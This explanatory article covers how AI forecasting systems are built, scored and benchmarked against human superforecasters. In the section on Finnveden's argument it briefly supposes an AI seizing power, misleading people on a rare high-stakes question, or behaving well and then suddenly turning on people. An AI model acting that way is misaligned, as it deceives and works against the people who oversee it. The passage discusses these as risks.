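# Building and testing AI systems that forecast world events

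## The case for AI forecasting, and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting uses artificial intelligence, nowadays mostly large language models, to estimate the probabilities of future events such as elections, wars, court rulings and economic figures. Older statistical programs extrapolate from past measurements, which works well when there are many measurements and the patterns in them continue. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from judgmental forecasting, in which a person makes a forecast by reasoning from the news and what they already know. People rely on judgment when past data are scarce, as they are for most political events, and language models have begun to automate this work.

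A forecasting question is a question about a future event, with exact written rules for deciding the answer. Settling it once the outcome is known is called resolution. In autumn 2026, for example, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, published a question about the AI developer Anthropic. The US Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a firm out of contracts, and FutureSearch asked whether the designation would be gone before 21 May 2027. The designation rested on two statutes, and the rules set a condition for each. A district court had already struck down the designation under one statute, and a Yes requires that this ruling has not been overturned on appeal. The designation was still in force under the other statute, and a Yes requires a court or the department to vacate it, rescind it or set it aside permanently.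 Temporary relief does not count, so if a judge only suspended the designation in April, the answer would still be No.

FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 11%. It estimated a roughly 90% chance that the earlier court victory would survive, so the forecast depended mostly on the second statute. A panel of appeal judges had upheld the designation under that statute by two to one in September, and Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The full court would have to agree, take briefs, hear argument and rule within about six months, but a comparable recent case took about that long just to reach argument. A settlement also looked unlikely, partly because government contracts bring in less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue.

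A forecast like this usually comes from a general-purpose language model inside a scaffold, a program that runs the model's searches, prompts and repeated forecasts. Such systems are now about as good as the best people. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that a team of ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots (AI systems entered in a tournament), but by a margin too small to tell from chance.

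### Finnveden's argument

In *Project ideas*, a January 2024 list of research proposals, Lukas Finnveden argued for deliberately working on AI's ability to forecast. He started from the view that most of the danger from powerful AI comes from mistakes. Hardly anyone wants an AI with its own aims to seize power, so if one does, it will most likely be because people underestimated the risk. Good advice that people trusted would prevent some of these mistakes, though how many is a matter of judgement. The argument depends heavily on its premise, so someone who thinks competition will push even well-informed people into danger should expect less from better forecasts.

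Finnveden expected advanced AI to make skilled research labour much cheaper, which would let society investigate more questions more thoroughly and settle some that now stay open for lack of evidence. The price of forecasts has already fallen. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), asked FutureSearch's system whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. He says top human forecasters would have needed weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong, and nobody will know before 2040.

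Forecasts are of little use if nobody can tell the good ones from the bad. Finnveden argued that AI is easier to test than people because developers can control what information reaches a model. People can't practise judging how likely the Soviet Union's collapse looked from 1980, an example from Zou and colleagues, because they already know what happened. A model whose training text ends before an event doesn't know the outcome, so researchers can try many methods on the same unseen questions and keep the ones that work. Finnveden added that a system that keeps getting such questions right is probably also reporting honestly. That inference is weaker, because a model might forecast well on ordinary questions and mislead on a rare one with high stakes. Finnveden himself acknowledged that AI could behave well in general and still turn on people suddenly.

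Another argument, from Finnveden, is that without deliberate effort, AI might learn to build dangerous technologies before it learns to advise on how to handle them. Current training methods work best with quick feedback, which building a technology provides because the thing either works or doesn't. Good analysis of how to handle the technology is much harder to check. Finnveden therefore wanted to speed up the advice, since leaving hard policy questions for later AI to help with could mean that the help comes after the trouble.

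Forecasting may not belong among the slow abilities, because a question about next month resolves next month and so provides quick feedback. The worry applies better to long-range questions. In a second post, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden noted that there would be no outcomes to train on beyond about a year. He hoped that researchers could use forecasts of one to twelve months to find out which kinds of reasoning work, then apply them to longer-range questions.

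Finnveden named forecasting as one of a few subjects where good AI advice would be especially useful early, since knowing roughly what is coming helps with every kind of risk. He thought conditional forecasts on events that people can affect would help even more. A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) contrasts an ordinary question, whether the Democrats will win the next election, with a conditional one, how a win would change the chance of a stock market crash. If a government weighing a treaty learns only that the chance of war is 20%, it knows how worried to be but not whether to sign. Learning that the chance is 10% with the treaty and 25% without it would help it decide, though the treaty may not cause the difference, because countries that sign treaties may be the ones that were already getting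 on. It is still unclear whether AI can make conditional forecasts well.

### Methods, and which of them would last

The simplest method Finnveden proposes is a backtest, in which an existing model with a known knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training data contain little or nothing) forecasts events that have happened since. The difficulty is that the model also needs news to read, and websites update old articles in ways that reveal what happened later. Forecasters use the term "leakage" for any route by which such information reaches the model.

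A more ambitious plan is to train models on text in date order. A language model learns by predicting the next word, so a model that read the world's text chronologically would practice forecasting throughout training, and developers could insert explicit questions along the way and score the answers. Nobody knew how much this would reduce the model's general ability. Developers normally shuffle their data and may go over it several times, which is hard to reconcile with strict date order. They would also have to commit to the ordering before starting an expensive training run, so Finnveden wanted small trials early. Finally, he suggested publishing evaluations of how well existing models forecast, which might give AI companies slightly more reason to improve them.

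Throughout the list, Finnveden prefers drawing out abilities that models already have to adding new ones. A misaligned model could use a hidden ability to seek power even if nobody had found it. Drawing the ability out shows people what the model can do and lets them use it, including to supervise other AI. Finnveden conceded that getting better at drawing out abilities could also speed up AI research, and took this as a reason to aim at useful, neglected targets such as forecasting and to avoid coding, which companies already had strong incentives to improve. The preference fits well with backtesting existing models but poorly with chronological training, which builds a new ability into a model from the start.

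In the Forethought post, from August 2024, Finnveden asked which of these projects would still matter in a few years. He saw two ways the work could be wasted. First, methods that build in human knowledge tend to do worse than methods that use more computing power, a pattern AI researchers call the bitter lesson. Second, companies would put huge effort anyway into making agents that can pursue long tasks, teaching them to use software made for people, and training models on machine-written data. Forecasting would benefit from this work, but a small project could add little to it. Alexander's estimate in November 2026 that general models trail specialised forecasting systems by only about six months suggests that Finnveden's worry was justified.

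A good benchmark might last longer. It can motivate people to beat it for years, and it shows clearly when models are getting seriously good. Finnveden also wanted governments and the leading AI companies to see demonstrations soon. They would have the most access to the strongest models, and he most wanted their decisions to be well informed. The earlier the technology impressed them, the earlier they might invest in it and prepare. He was only "somewhat" persuaded by this indirect route. People might judge AI by how clever it generally seems and ignore a forecasting score. Forecasting with explicit probabilities had also never really caught on among human professionals, though he guessed that it would catch on more easily with AI, because AI developers already measure everything numerically.

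He also proposed having AI write and settle forecasting questions in bulk, but worried that models were not yet good enough, which they now are. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a FutureSearch system that produced 1,499 questions, mostly from news articles. An estimated 4% or so were unusable, based on a sample of 100 that an expert checked by hand, compared with roughly 8% historically on Metaculus, a leading forecasting platform where people write the questions.

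### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. FutureSearch's 11% forecast will score 0.012 if the designation against Anthropic stands and 0.792 if it falls. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is 70%, a forecaster who reports 70% scores 0.09 when it happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who exaggerates to 90% has a worse expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%. In general, if the true chance is p, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and the second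 is zero only when f equals p. If the penalty were the plain distance between f and o, the average penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Statisticians call a rule under which the honest report has the best expected score a proper scoring rule.

A single outcome is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22, only 0.01 worse than a forecast of 70%, and luck moves the scores on any single question by far more than that. It would take about 340 independent questions of this kind for the gap to be two standard errors above zero, so researchers want hundreds of questions.

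Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events that a forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. It is a virtue, but a forecaster can have it and still say almost nothing. About 29% of the questions in the set by Bosse and colleagues resolved Yes. Anyone who answered 29% to every one of them would have been almost perfectly calibrated, without telling a single likely event from an unlikely one. Bosse and colleagues separate the two qualities by sorting forecasts into ten bins and splitting the score:

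Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecasts in a bin and how often those events happened. Refinement is the average squared gap between how often the events in a bin happened and the overall rate, so it is large when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate. Here it is 0.29 × 0.71, or about 0.21, which is also the Brier score for forecasting 29% every time. On these questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini had a slightly smaller calibration error than the larger GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018) but a worse Brier score (0.155 against 0.149), because its refinement was lower.

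### Human yardsticks

A Brier score means little by itself, because it depends on how hard the questions are. In the experience of Bosse and colleagues, the answer is almost always No to questions about whether a large institution will act within three months on a plan it has just announced. Anyone who keeps saying No will therefore score well on a set full of such questions. The sensible comparison is with people answering the same questions.

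The easiest forecast to get is a crowd forecast, which combines the forecasts of everyone who answered. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median, giving recent forecasts more weight. A prediction market derives a probability from trades instead. If a contract sells for 30 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, the market's probability for that event is about 30%. Traders have money at stake, which makes the price more accurate, but some of them also look for resolution rules that differ from the plain meaning of the question. The price then reflects the probability of something slightly different from what the question seems to ask.

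Superforecasters are a harder test. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and wondered what their expertise amounted to. Tetlock and colleagues later ran forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters are people with a record of top accuracy in those tournaments or their successors. Metaculus also pays a group of Pro forecasters, chosen for their strong records, and uses a team of ten of them as its benchmark for bots. The Pros do better than the Metaculus crowd, so a bot that only matches the crowd is still less accurate than the Pros.

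### Autocast

Finnveden cited one earlier example of the kind of work he wanted, a 2022 paper by Zou and colleagues. Their dataset, Autocast, contains 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments and more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by date. They trained models on questions from before mid-2021 and tested them on questions that resolved in the following year, letting each model retrieve only articles published before a question closed. They added negated versions of the true/false questions so that always answering No would score no better than guessing, which would get 50%.

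The best model scored 65%, compared with 92% for the human crowd. On multiple-choice questions, the best model scored 37%, the crowd 81%, and guessing 22%. Models that could not look up news did worse, and one model family that had done well on other language tests scored close to chance. The crowd's figure somewhat overstates human foresight, since Zou and colleagues used its last forecast before each question closed, when much of the news was already in. But the models with news access could also read the news up to that point, and they still scored far lower. By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

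Autocast could not measure the change. *AutoCast++* (2023), which later attempted the same questions with better selection of news articles, left newer language models out of its comparisons because training text from after mid-2021 may contain the answers. The same problem now rules out every leading model, so a fair test needs questions that were still open when the model's training data ended.

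## How an AI forecasting system is built

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that came close to the accuracy of a human crowd. Newer systems use much stronger models but have a similar layout, so this one is a good introduction to the parts. Halawi and colleagues collected 5,516 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms and prediction markets. They kept 914 for testing, all published after 1 June 2023, by which time the models' training data had ended. They used the rest, which had all resolved before that date, to train the system and choose its settings.

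### One question, step by step

One of the questions, opened on 17 April 2023, was whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May. SpaceX had just called off a launch because of a frozen valve.

The system first asks a language model for search queries. A simple request produces obvious searches, so a second prompt breaks the question into sub-questions and searches for each. For an election, the simple request finds polls, and the sub-questions add searches about campaign money and the economy. For Starship, the sub-questions might cover the valve repair and how quickly SpaceX usually tries again after a postponement. The system sends the queries to two news services and requests only articles published between the question's opening and the date of the simulated forecast.

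A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, rates each article's relevance from the title and first 250 words, and the program drops the low scorers. GPT-3.5 then summarises the rest for the forecasting model. The forecasting model restates the question, adds background information from its training, and writes arguments for each outcome. It weighs the arguments and gives a first probability. It then checks that probability for over- or underconfidence, takes into account how often similar things have happened, and gives a final probability.

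The system makes six forecasts. GPT-4 makes three, each from a different prompt, and a version of GPT-4 trained for forecasting makes the other three. The system then combines them using a trimmed mean, which leaves out extreme values before averaging. If the six forecasts were 55%, 60%, 62%, 65%, 70% and 95%, dropping the highest and lowest would give 64%, whereas a plain average would give 68%.

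Halawi and colleagues simulated forecasts at up to five dates per question, spaced more closely near the start. For the Starship question, their formula gives dates about 1.6, 2.7, 4.4, 7.3 and 12 days after the question opened. Only the first two count, because the rocket lifted off after three days.

The trained version of GPT-4 needed examples of good reasoning, and few human forecasters write theirs down. Halawi and colleagues therefore ran the system on the training questions with many different prompts and settings. This produced 73,632 pieces of reasoning, each ending in a probability, and they kept those that scored better than the crowd. But a reckless guess can beat the crowd by luck. If the crowd gives an event a 60% chance and it happens, a forecast of 99% scores better, whether or not such confidence was justified. To limit this problem, they threw out forecasts more than 15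 percentage points from the crowd's, and trained the model to give the average of its own forecast and the crowd's. That left 13,253 examples, of which they could afford to use the newest 6,000. As a result, the model never saw an example in which sharp disagreement with the crowd was right.

| Forecaster | Brier score on the test questions |
|---|---|
| Best model on its own | 0.208 |
| System without news or fine-tuning | 0.206 |
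| System with news, without fine-tuning | 0.186 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |
| Full system averaged with the crowd | 0.146 |

News helped most, lowering the score by 0.020. Fine-tuning lowered it by another 0.007, and the elaborate prompt had almost no effect by itself. The crowd still scored much better than the system. The average in the last row gives the crowd four times the system's weight, and it beats the crowd alone by only about one standard error of the crowd's score.

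Halawi and colleagues also found a setting in which the system beat the crowd. The system forecast only when the crowd was between 30% and 70%, the date was among the first three of the five, and the search had found at least five relevant articles. On these forecasts, 22% of the total, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247, both only slightly better than the 0.25 that always saying 50% would have scored. The system tended to hedge, which hurt it when the crowd was rightly confident but did little harm here. It also needed the crowd's forecast to decide when to make its own. Much of the advantage disappeared on new questions. Where the crowd was uncertain, the system scored 0.199 and the crowd 0.246 on the questions used to find the system's strengths, but they scored 0.238 and 0.240 on the test questions.

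### What a scaffold adds now

The company Cassi has one of the most accurate systems on ForecastBench, a live benchmark, and its design closely resembles that of Halawi and colleagues. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the system writes sub-questions and search queries, fetches current pages through the search service Tavily, and filters them for relevance and recency. It then collects forecasts from several models, which at the time were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Another language model reviews the reasoning behind these forecasts and produces the final one, whereas Halawi and colleagues used a trimmed mean. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi had improved how the system gathers and organises information but had kept the overall architecture.

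xAI did much less. It gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question, web search, a search of posts on X and a tool for running code, and averaged eight forecasts. In July, submissions from both companies were statistically level with superforecasters on the benchmark. A strong model can evidently do for itself much of what a scaffold once had to do for it.

GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, instead added more research. It consults the news service AskNews, two Perplexity research models and GPT-5's web search in parallel. It also takes screenshots of the web pages linked in a question's rules and has a model read them, which should help it avoid misjudging what counts as a Yes. For numerical questions it produces a probability distribution, and it combines several runs into one forecast. This description comes from the bot's maker, and Metaculus doesn't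 claim that any particular part explains the win.

Metaculus also enters simple template bots, which give a model a summary of recent news and a single prompt with instructions to consider how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and how each outcome might come about. In the first four tournaments, the best of these bots finished fourth, sixth, first and second. In spring 2026, none reached the top ten and only one the top twenty. Some competitors used GPT-5.4 while the twelve best template bots ran on older models, so these rankings don't isolate the effect of the scaffold.

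Metaculus has estimated that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of model progress. In its fall 2025 tournament, the five best bots beat comparable bots without scaffolds by 5 to 11 points per question, and plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. The estimate probably overstates the value of scaffolds in general, because the top five bots in a large field probably had luck as well as skill. People in the field told Alexander, for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that nine months was too low by July 2026. His own estimate in November was six months.

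It is unclear which parts of a scaffold matter. After surveying 39 bot makers in fall 2025, Metaculus concluded that scaffolding makes more difference once everybody uses a leading model. Among that season's prize winners, bots tended to score better if they never gave probabilities very close to 0% or 100%, or if they explicitly calculated how often similar events had happened. Neither pattern recurred in spring 2026, when Metaculus compared 33 features across about 42 bots and found none significantly correlated with accuracy after correcting for the number of comparisons. The strongest correlation, 0.42, was with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast. The choice of model may still matter more than any part of the scaffold, though 42 bots are too few to rule out that some scaffolding features help.

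### Training on real outcomes

Halawi and colleagues avoided training directly on outcomes, because this can harm calibration. Later developers have trained on outcomes using reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a question, a program scores each against the outcome, and training makes the reasoning behind the better attempts more likely. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used this method to train a small model that matched OpenAI's much larger o1. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that this training improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B, an open model, by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model also beat a Qwen model seven times its size.

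The forecasting company Mantic has taken this furthest, using a training service from Thinking Machines Lab. In March 2026, Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* described a training run on about 10,000 questions. Other AI agents did the research beforehand, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b learned only to turn that research into forecasts. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, it gained about 3 points instead of 7. The trained model was also useful because its forecasts differed from those of other accurate models. The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found included two from this model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

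In its next run, described in Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), Mantic trained a model called Inkling 2 Small to do the research as well. This required far more questions than people write. About 848,000 numerical questions resolved on three big platforms in 2026, but only about 3,900 remained after Mantic removed duplicates, sports, weather, crypto prices and trivia. So Mantic used language models to generate 45,000 questions from the news, such as how many vessels Japan's Foreign Ministry would report as remaining in the Persian Gulf by a certain date. *Curating the Future*, which also used questions generated from news, found that training on them directly made performance worse, and that they helped only after curation.

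During training, the model could search only information available when each question was asked. Mantic keeps its own copy of Wikipedia's complete revision history, so the model can read any article as it stood on a past date. The company stores other data too, because fetching everything from outside services would have made the training run take about nine years.

Single outcomes are also a noisy training signal. In a simulation by Mantic, an overconfident forecast outscored a calibrated one 60% of the time, although the calibrated one was well ahead on average because the overconfident one scored so badly when it missed. When a model is rewarded on single outcomes, most of them may therefore push it towards overconfidence. To reduce this noise, Mantic based part of the reward on a reference forecast from several leading models. This steadies the training much as averaging with the crowd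 did for Halawi and colleagues. It has a similar drawback, because the reward partly favours repeating any mistake the leading models share.

Mantic found the resulting system about as accurate as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at medium effort, at one-fifteenth of the cost per forecast. The comparison used 200 numerical questions, with forecasts dated after 15 September 2026, when the model's training data ended. This is encouraging, but Mantic ran the comparison itself, and 200 questions are too few to distinguish systems of similar skill. The results were published on 24 November, so no forecast covered more than ten weeks.

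Finnveden's more ambitious plan, to train a model from the start on text in date order, seems to have led to little. Developers have instead taken finished models and trained them on outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why the order of the questions still matters. A model that has trained on who won an election can work out who won the primaries before it. Sorting the questions by date would prevent this, but the paper argues that it still wouldn't properly simulate forecasting further ahead, because a model that has trained on everything up to yesterday gets much less practice at predicting next year than at predicting today.

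### Why backtests mislead

Waiting for new questions to resolve takes months, so developers do much of their work on old ones. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* says that most of the work behind the company's leading bot used settled questions, though the company treats live tournaments as the authoritative test. This approach is sensible because a backtest, which scores a system on settled questions, can show which of two designs is better even if it overstates the accuracy of both, provided it does so about equally. It is much less reliable evidence that a system matches human forecasters, who had no chance of seeing leaked information about the outcomes.

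Search results are one source of leakage. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and asked for pages from before 2020. The top result had the wrong date and contained later information. The next was an article about how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to that search only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A filter that checks pages for later facts could catch the first page but miss the second, because later events affected which pages the search engine returned, and the second page's text may contain no later facts.

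The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher uses the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be No. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset gave away their answers by resolving early. The Starship question also resolved early, but its deadline had passed by the time of the test, so either answer was possible.

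Developers publish a model's knowledge cutoff as guidance for users, not as a guarantee. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They couldn't prove that the model had been trained on data from after its stated cutoff, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model might have guessed the day.

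Researchers often look for leakage by checking whether a model does better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, by up to 0.061. Models legitimately know more about the period near their cutoff, so their performance declines on later questions even without leakage, and the check can't distinguish the two.

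Zhang and Stadie also show why a small leak distorts scores so much. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value h to the outcome o. The remaining error is (1 − w)(h − o), so the Brier score falls from (h − o)² to (1 − w)²(h − o)². For example, if an honest forecaster gives 40% to an event that then happens, the score is 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, cuts the score by three quarters, to 0.09. Leaks lower scores most on questions whose outcomes surprised people, which are also the questions that best separate good forecasters from mediocre ones.

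Backtests can be useful if researchers check them for leakage. One check is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since a model's knowledge should fade gradually if there is no leakage. Researchers can also compare the model with a related one whose training ended earlier. Zhang and Stadie planted leaks in test models and detected them with these methods. They then found no significant leakage, at the cutoffs they tested, in five leading models whose scores had looked suspicious on the ordinary check.

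The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, shows how hard it is to settle a claim of human-level accuracy by comparing scores. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that search the news, choosing each search based on the results of the last, and a supervisor agent that reconciles their forecasts. The final stage makes the forecasts more extreme, because the models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. Raising the odds to the power 1.5, for example, would turn 70% into 78%. On two sets of settled ForecastBench questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median forecast.

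Alur and colleagues checked for leakage and found it in 1.65% of search results. Even that much could matter, because the AIA Forecaster's lead over superforecasters was only 0.003. If a question would have scored 0.2 without a leak, a leak that moved the forecast halfway to the truth would lower that score by 0.15, so such leaks on 2% of questions would account for the whole lead. Nobody knows whether this happened. A live test in August 2025 avoided the problem, but it compared the system with prediction markets instead of superforecasters and covered only 64 questions, which Alur and colleagues acknowledged was too few to tell the system and the markets apart. The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so if a gap of 0.01 takes about 340 to detect, a gap of 0.003 takes about 3,800, provided the scores vary as much from question to question. The AIA Forecaster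 was clearly good, but the evidence that it matched superforecasters in 2025 was weak.

### Replaying the evidence

Two test environments from late 2026 are designed to keep the speed of a backtest without leaking later information. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions every two days while the questions were still open. Once the outcomes were known, they gave different models the stored results in order. The stored results can't include anything from after the collection date, and hindsight can't have affected how they were ranked. The researchers also hid pages showing a question's market price, because a model could have copied it. When they reran the same searches with date filters after the questions had settled, the results all but revealed the outcome for up to 92% of questions.

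Replay also allows a fair comparison of a system's parts, because every model reads the same pages. All the models that Tao and colleagues tested were less accurate than the market. Switching the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Where a model was much less accurate than the market, lacking public information seemed to explain nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading the evidence did. This fits what Halawi and colleagues found about the value of news. But models in a replay can't choose their own searches, so it can't test one of the skills that Mantic now trains.

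Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, let the models search freely. They posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 and supplied an archive of about 20 million news captures from before that date. Models could also search the live web, but another model, which saw neither the question nor the answer, first checked each page for information from after that date and withheld 16% of pages. A more careful recheck of 3,087 decisions found 14 pages that it should have withheld but didn't.

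Searching improved all eight models that could use it, and the ones that read the most pages gained the most. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained relatively little. On the 54 questions with a market price, the best models were about as accurate as the market. Some leakage is still possible, because a present-day search engine selects the web pages that go to the checker. The questions also stop being a fair test once developers train models on text from after 1 July, so Wang and colleagues automated most of the work of writing new ones for later dates.

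## Live benchmarks and how AI compares with the best human forecasters

The surest way to prevent leakage is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench does this and also compares AI with superforecasters. Every two weeks the institute publishes 500 new questions, and a program updates the scores nightly as outcomes become known.

Half of the questions are market questions from the platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One from summer 2026 was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. Entrants give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, each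 for a different date. A new entrant waits 50 days to join the main leaderboard, so that enough of its questions have resolved.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Entrants that join at different times answer different questions, so their plain Brier scores aren't comparable. The superforecasters and the newest models, for example, have no questions in common. The institute therefore estimates each question's difficulty and subtracts the estimate from its scores. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis of the benchmark's data and code, reports that the estimate for market questions is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Suppose the price is 40% and the event happens. The market scores 0.36, and an entrant who said 50% scores 0.25, for an adjusted score of −0.11. A negative score means the entrant did better than the market.

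Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well models did on them. If the same model does worse on a later set of questions, the later set was probably harder. But a model's knowledge goes out of date, which can make later questions look harder than they are. The institute therefore leaves out models whose training data ended more than a year earlier. Because of this limit, no single model can link the people who forecast in 2024 to the systems of 2026. The comparison has to go through several generations of models, and errors can build up.

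The adjustment still made rankings much more accurate in the institute's simulations. Dominus reports that rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score. For the leaderboard, the institute adds the average difficulty back in and converts the result to a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100.

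### From a clear human lead to likely parity

*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reported the benchmark's first results, in which the superforecasters' median forecast was more accurate than the best model's (p < 0.001). Leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, were only about as accurate as the median forecast from a survey of the general public, even when they were given news articles and a crowd forecast.

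By January 2026 the superforecasters' lead had shrunk to 0.017 Brier points, which the Forecasting Research Institute equated with about a year of AI progress. The institute extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval of January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, four months ahead of the central estimate, it announced that several systems had probably reached parity. Cassi's system performed best, followed closely by submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind.

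Lightning Rod, a company that competes on the benchmark, reported in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that superforecasters were still narrowly first overall in early July. The Forecasting Research Institute gave a p-value of 0.41 for the comparison with Cassi, which means that if the two were equally accurate, luck alone would put the superforecasters at least that far ahead about 41% of the time. This result gives no real reason to think that superforecasters are better, but it doesn't show that the two are equal, because a small human lead could easily produce the same result. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so the evidence in those comparisons leans somewhat towards the humans.

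On market questions, Dominus puts Cassi's May submission 0.022 Brier points ahead of the market (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040) and the superforecasters 0.017 ahead (0.002 to 0.035). Combining the two intervals gives a range for the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters, from about 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour. If 0.017 points corresponds to a year of progress, either side could be a year ahead on these questions. The main problem is that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, and those 57 determine half of their overall score.

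The evidence for AI is stronger on dataset questions. AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May, and by mid-July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. The institute thinks these questions may suit language models because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before. It regards market questions as a better test of humanlike skill because many concern one-off events. Cassi had moved ahead of the superforecasters on market questions too.

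### The human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected a week later in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their views, and the company cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

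The human score is the median of 39 superforecasters' forecasts, and a median is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. For that reason, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* called the comparison unfair to AI. But Cassi also combines several models, so the comparison is between two groups, with little discussion within either. Nobody knows how much better the superforecasters would have done as a team.

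Another difficulty is that the human round dates from 2024. On market questions, the benchmark measures everyone against the market, which assumes that markets were as hard to beat then as they are now. If prices have become more accurate since, the superforecasters' lead over the market in 2024 makes them look better than they would against today's prices. However, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that top human forecasters now use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, so a superforecaster today might well beat one from 2024.

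In its own announcement, the institute had listed the main weaknesses, saying that its human forecasts dated from 2024, that the extrapolation grows less reliable over time, and that the results fit parity better than AI superiority. It also planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Results don't seem to have appeared by early December, and on 19 November Alexander was still citing the July announcement. Good Judgment worries that a new round with the same design would update the baseline without fixing its other flaws.

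### How much entrants add to the market price

The institute gives entrants each market question along with the market's price from ten days before the deadline, so a model can do fairly well by repeating that price. Good Judgment noted that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and complained that nobody had checked whether the top systems' forecasts also closely matched the prices.

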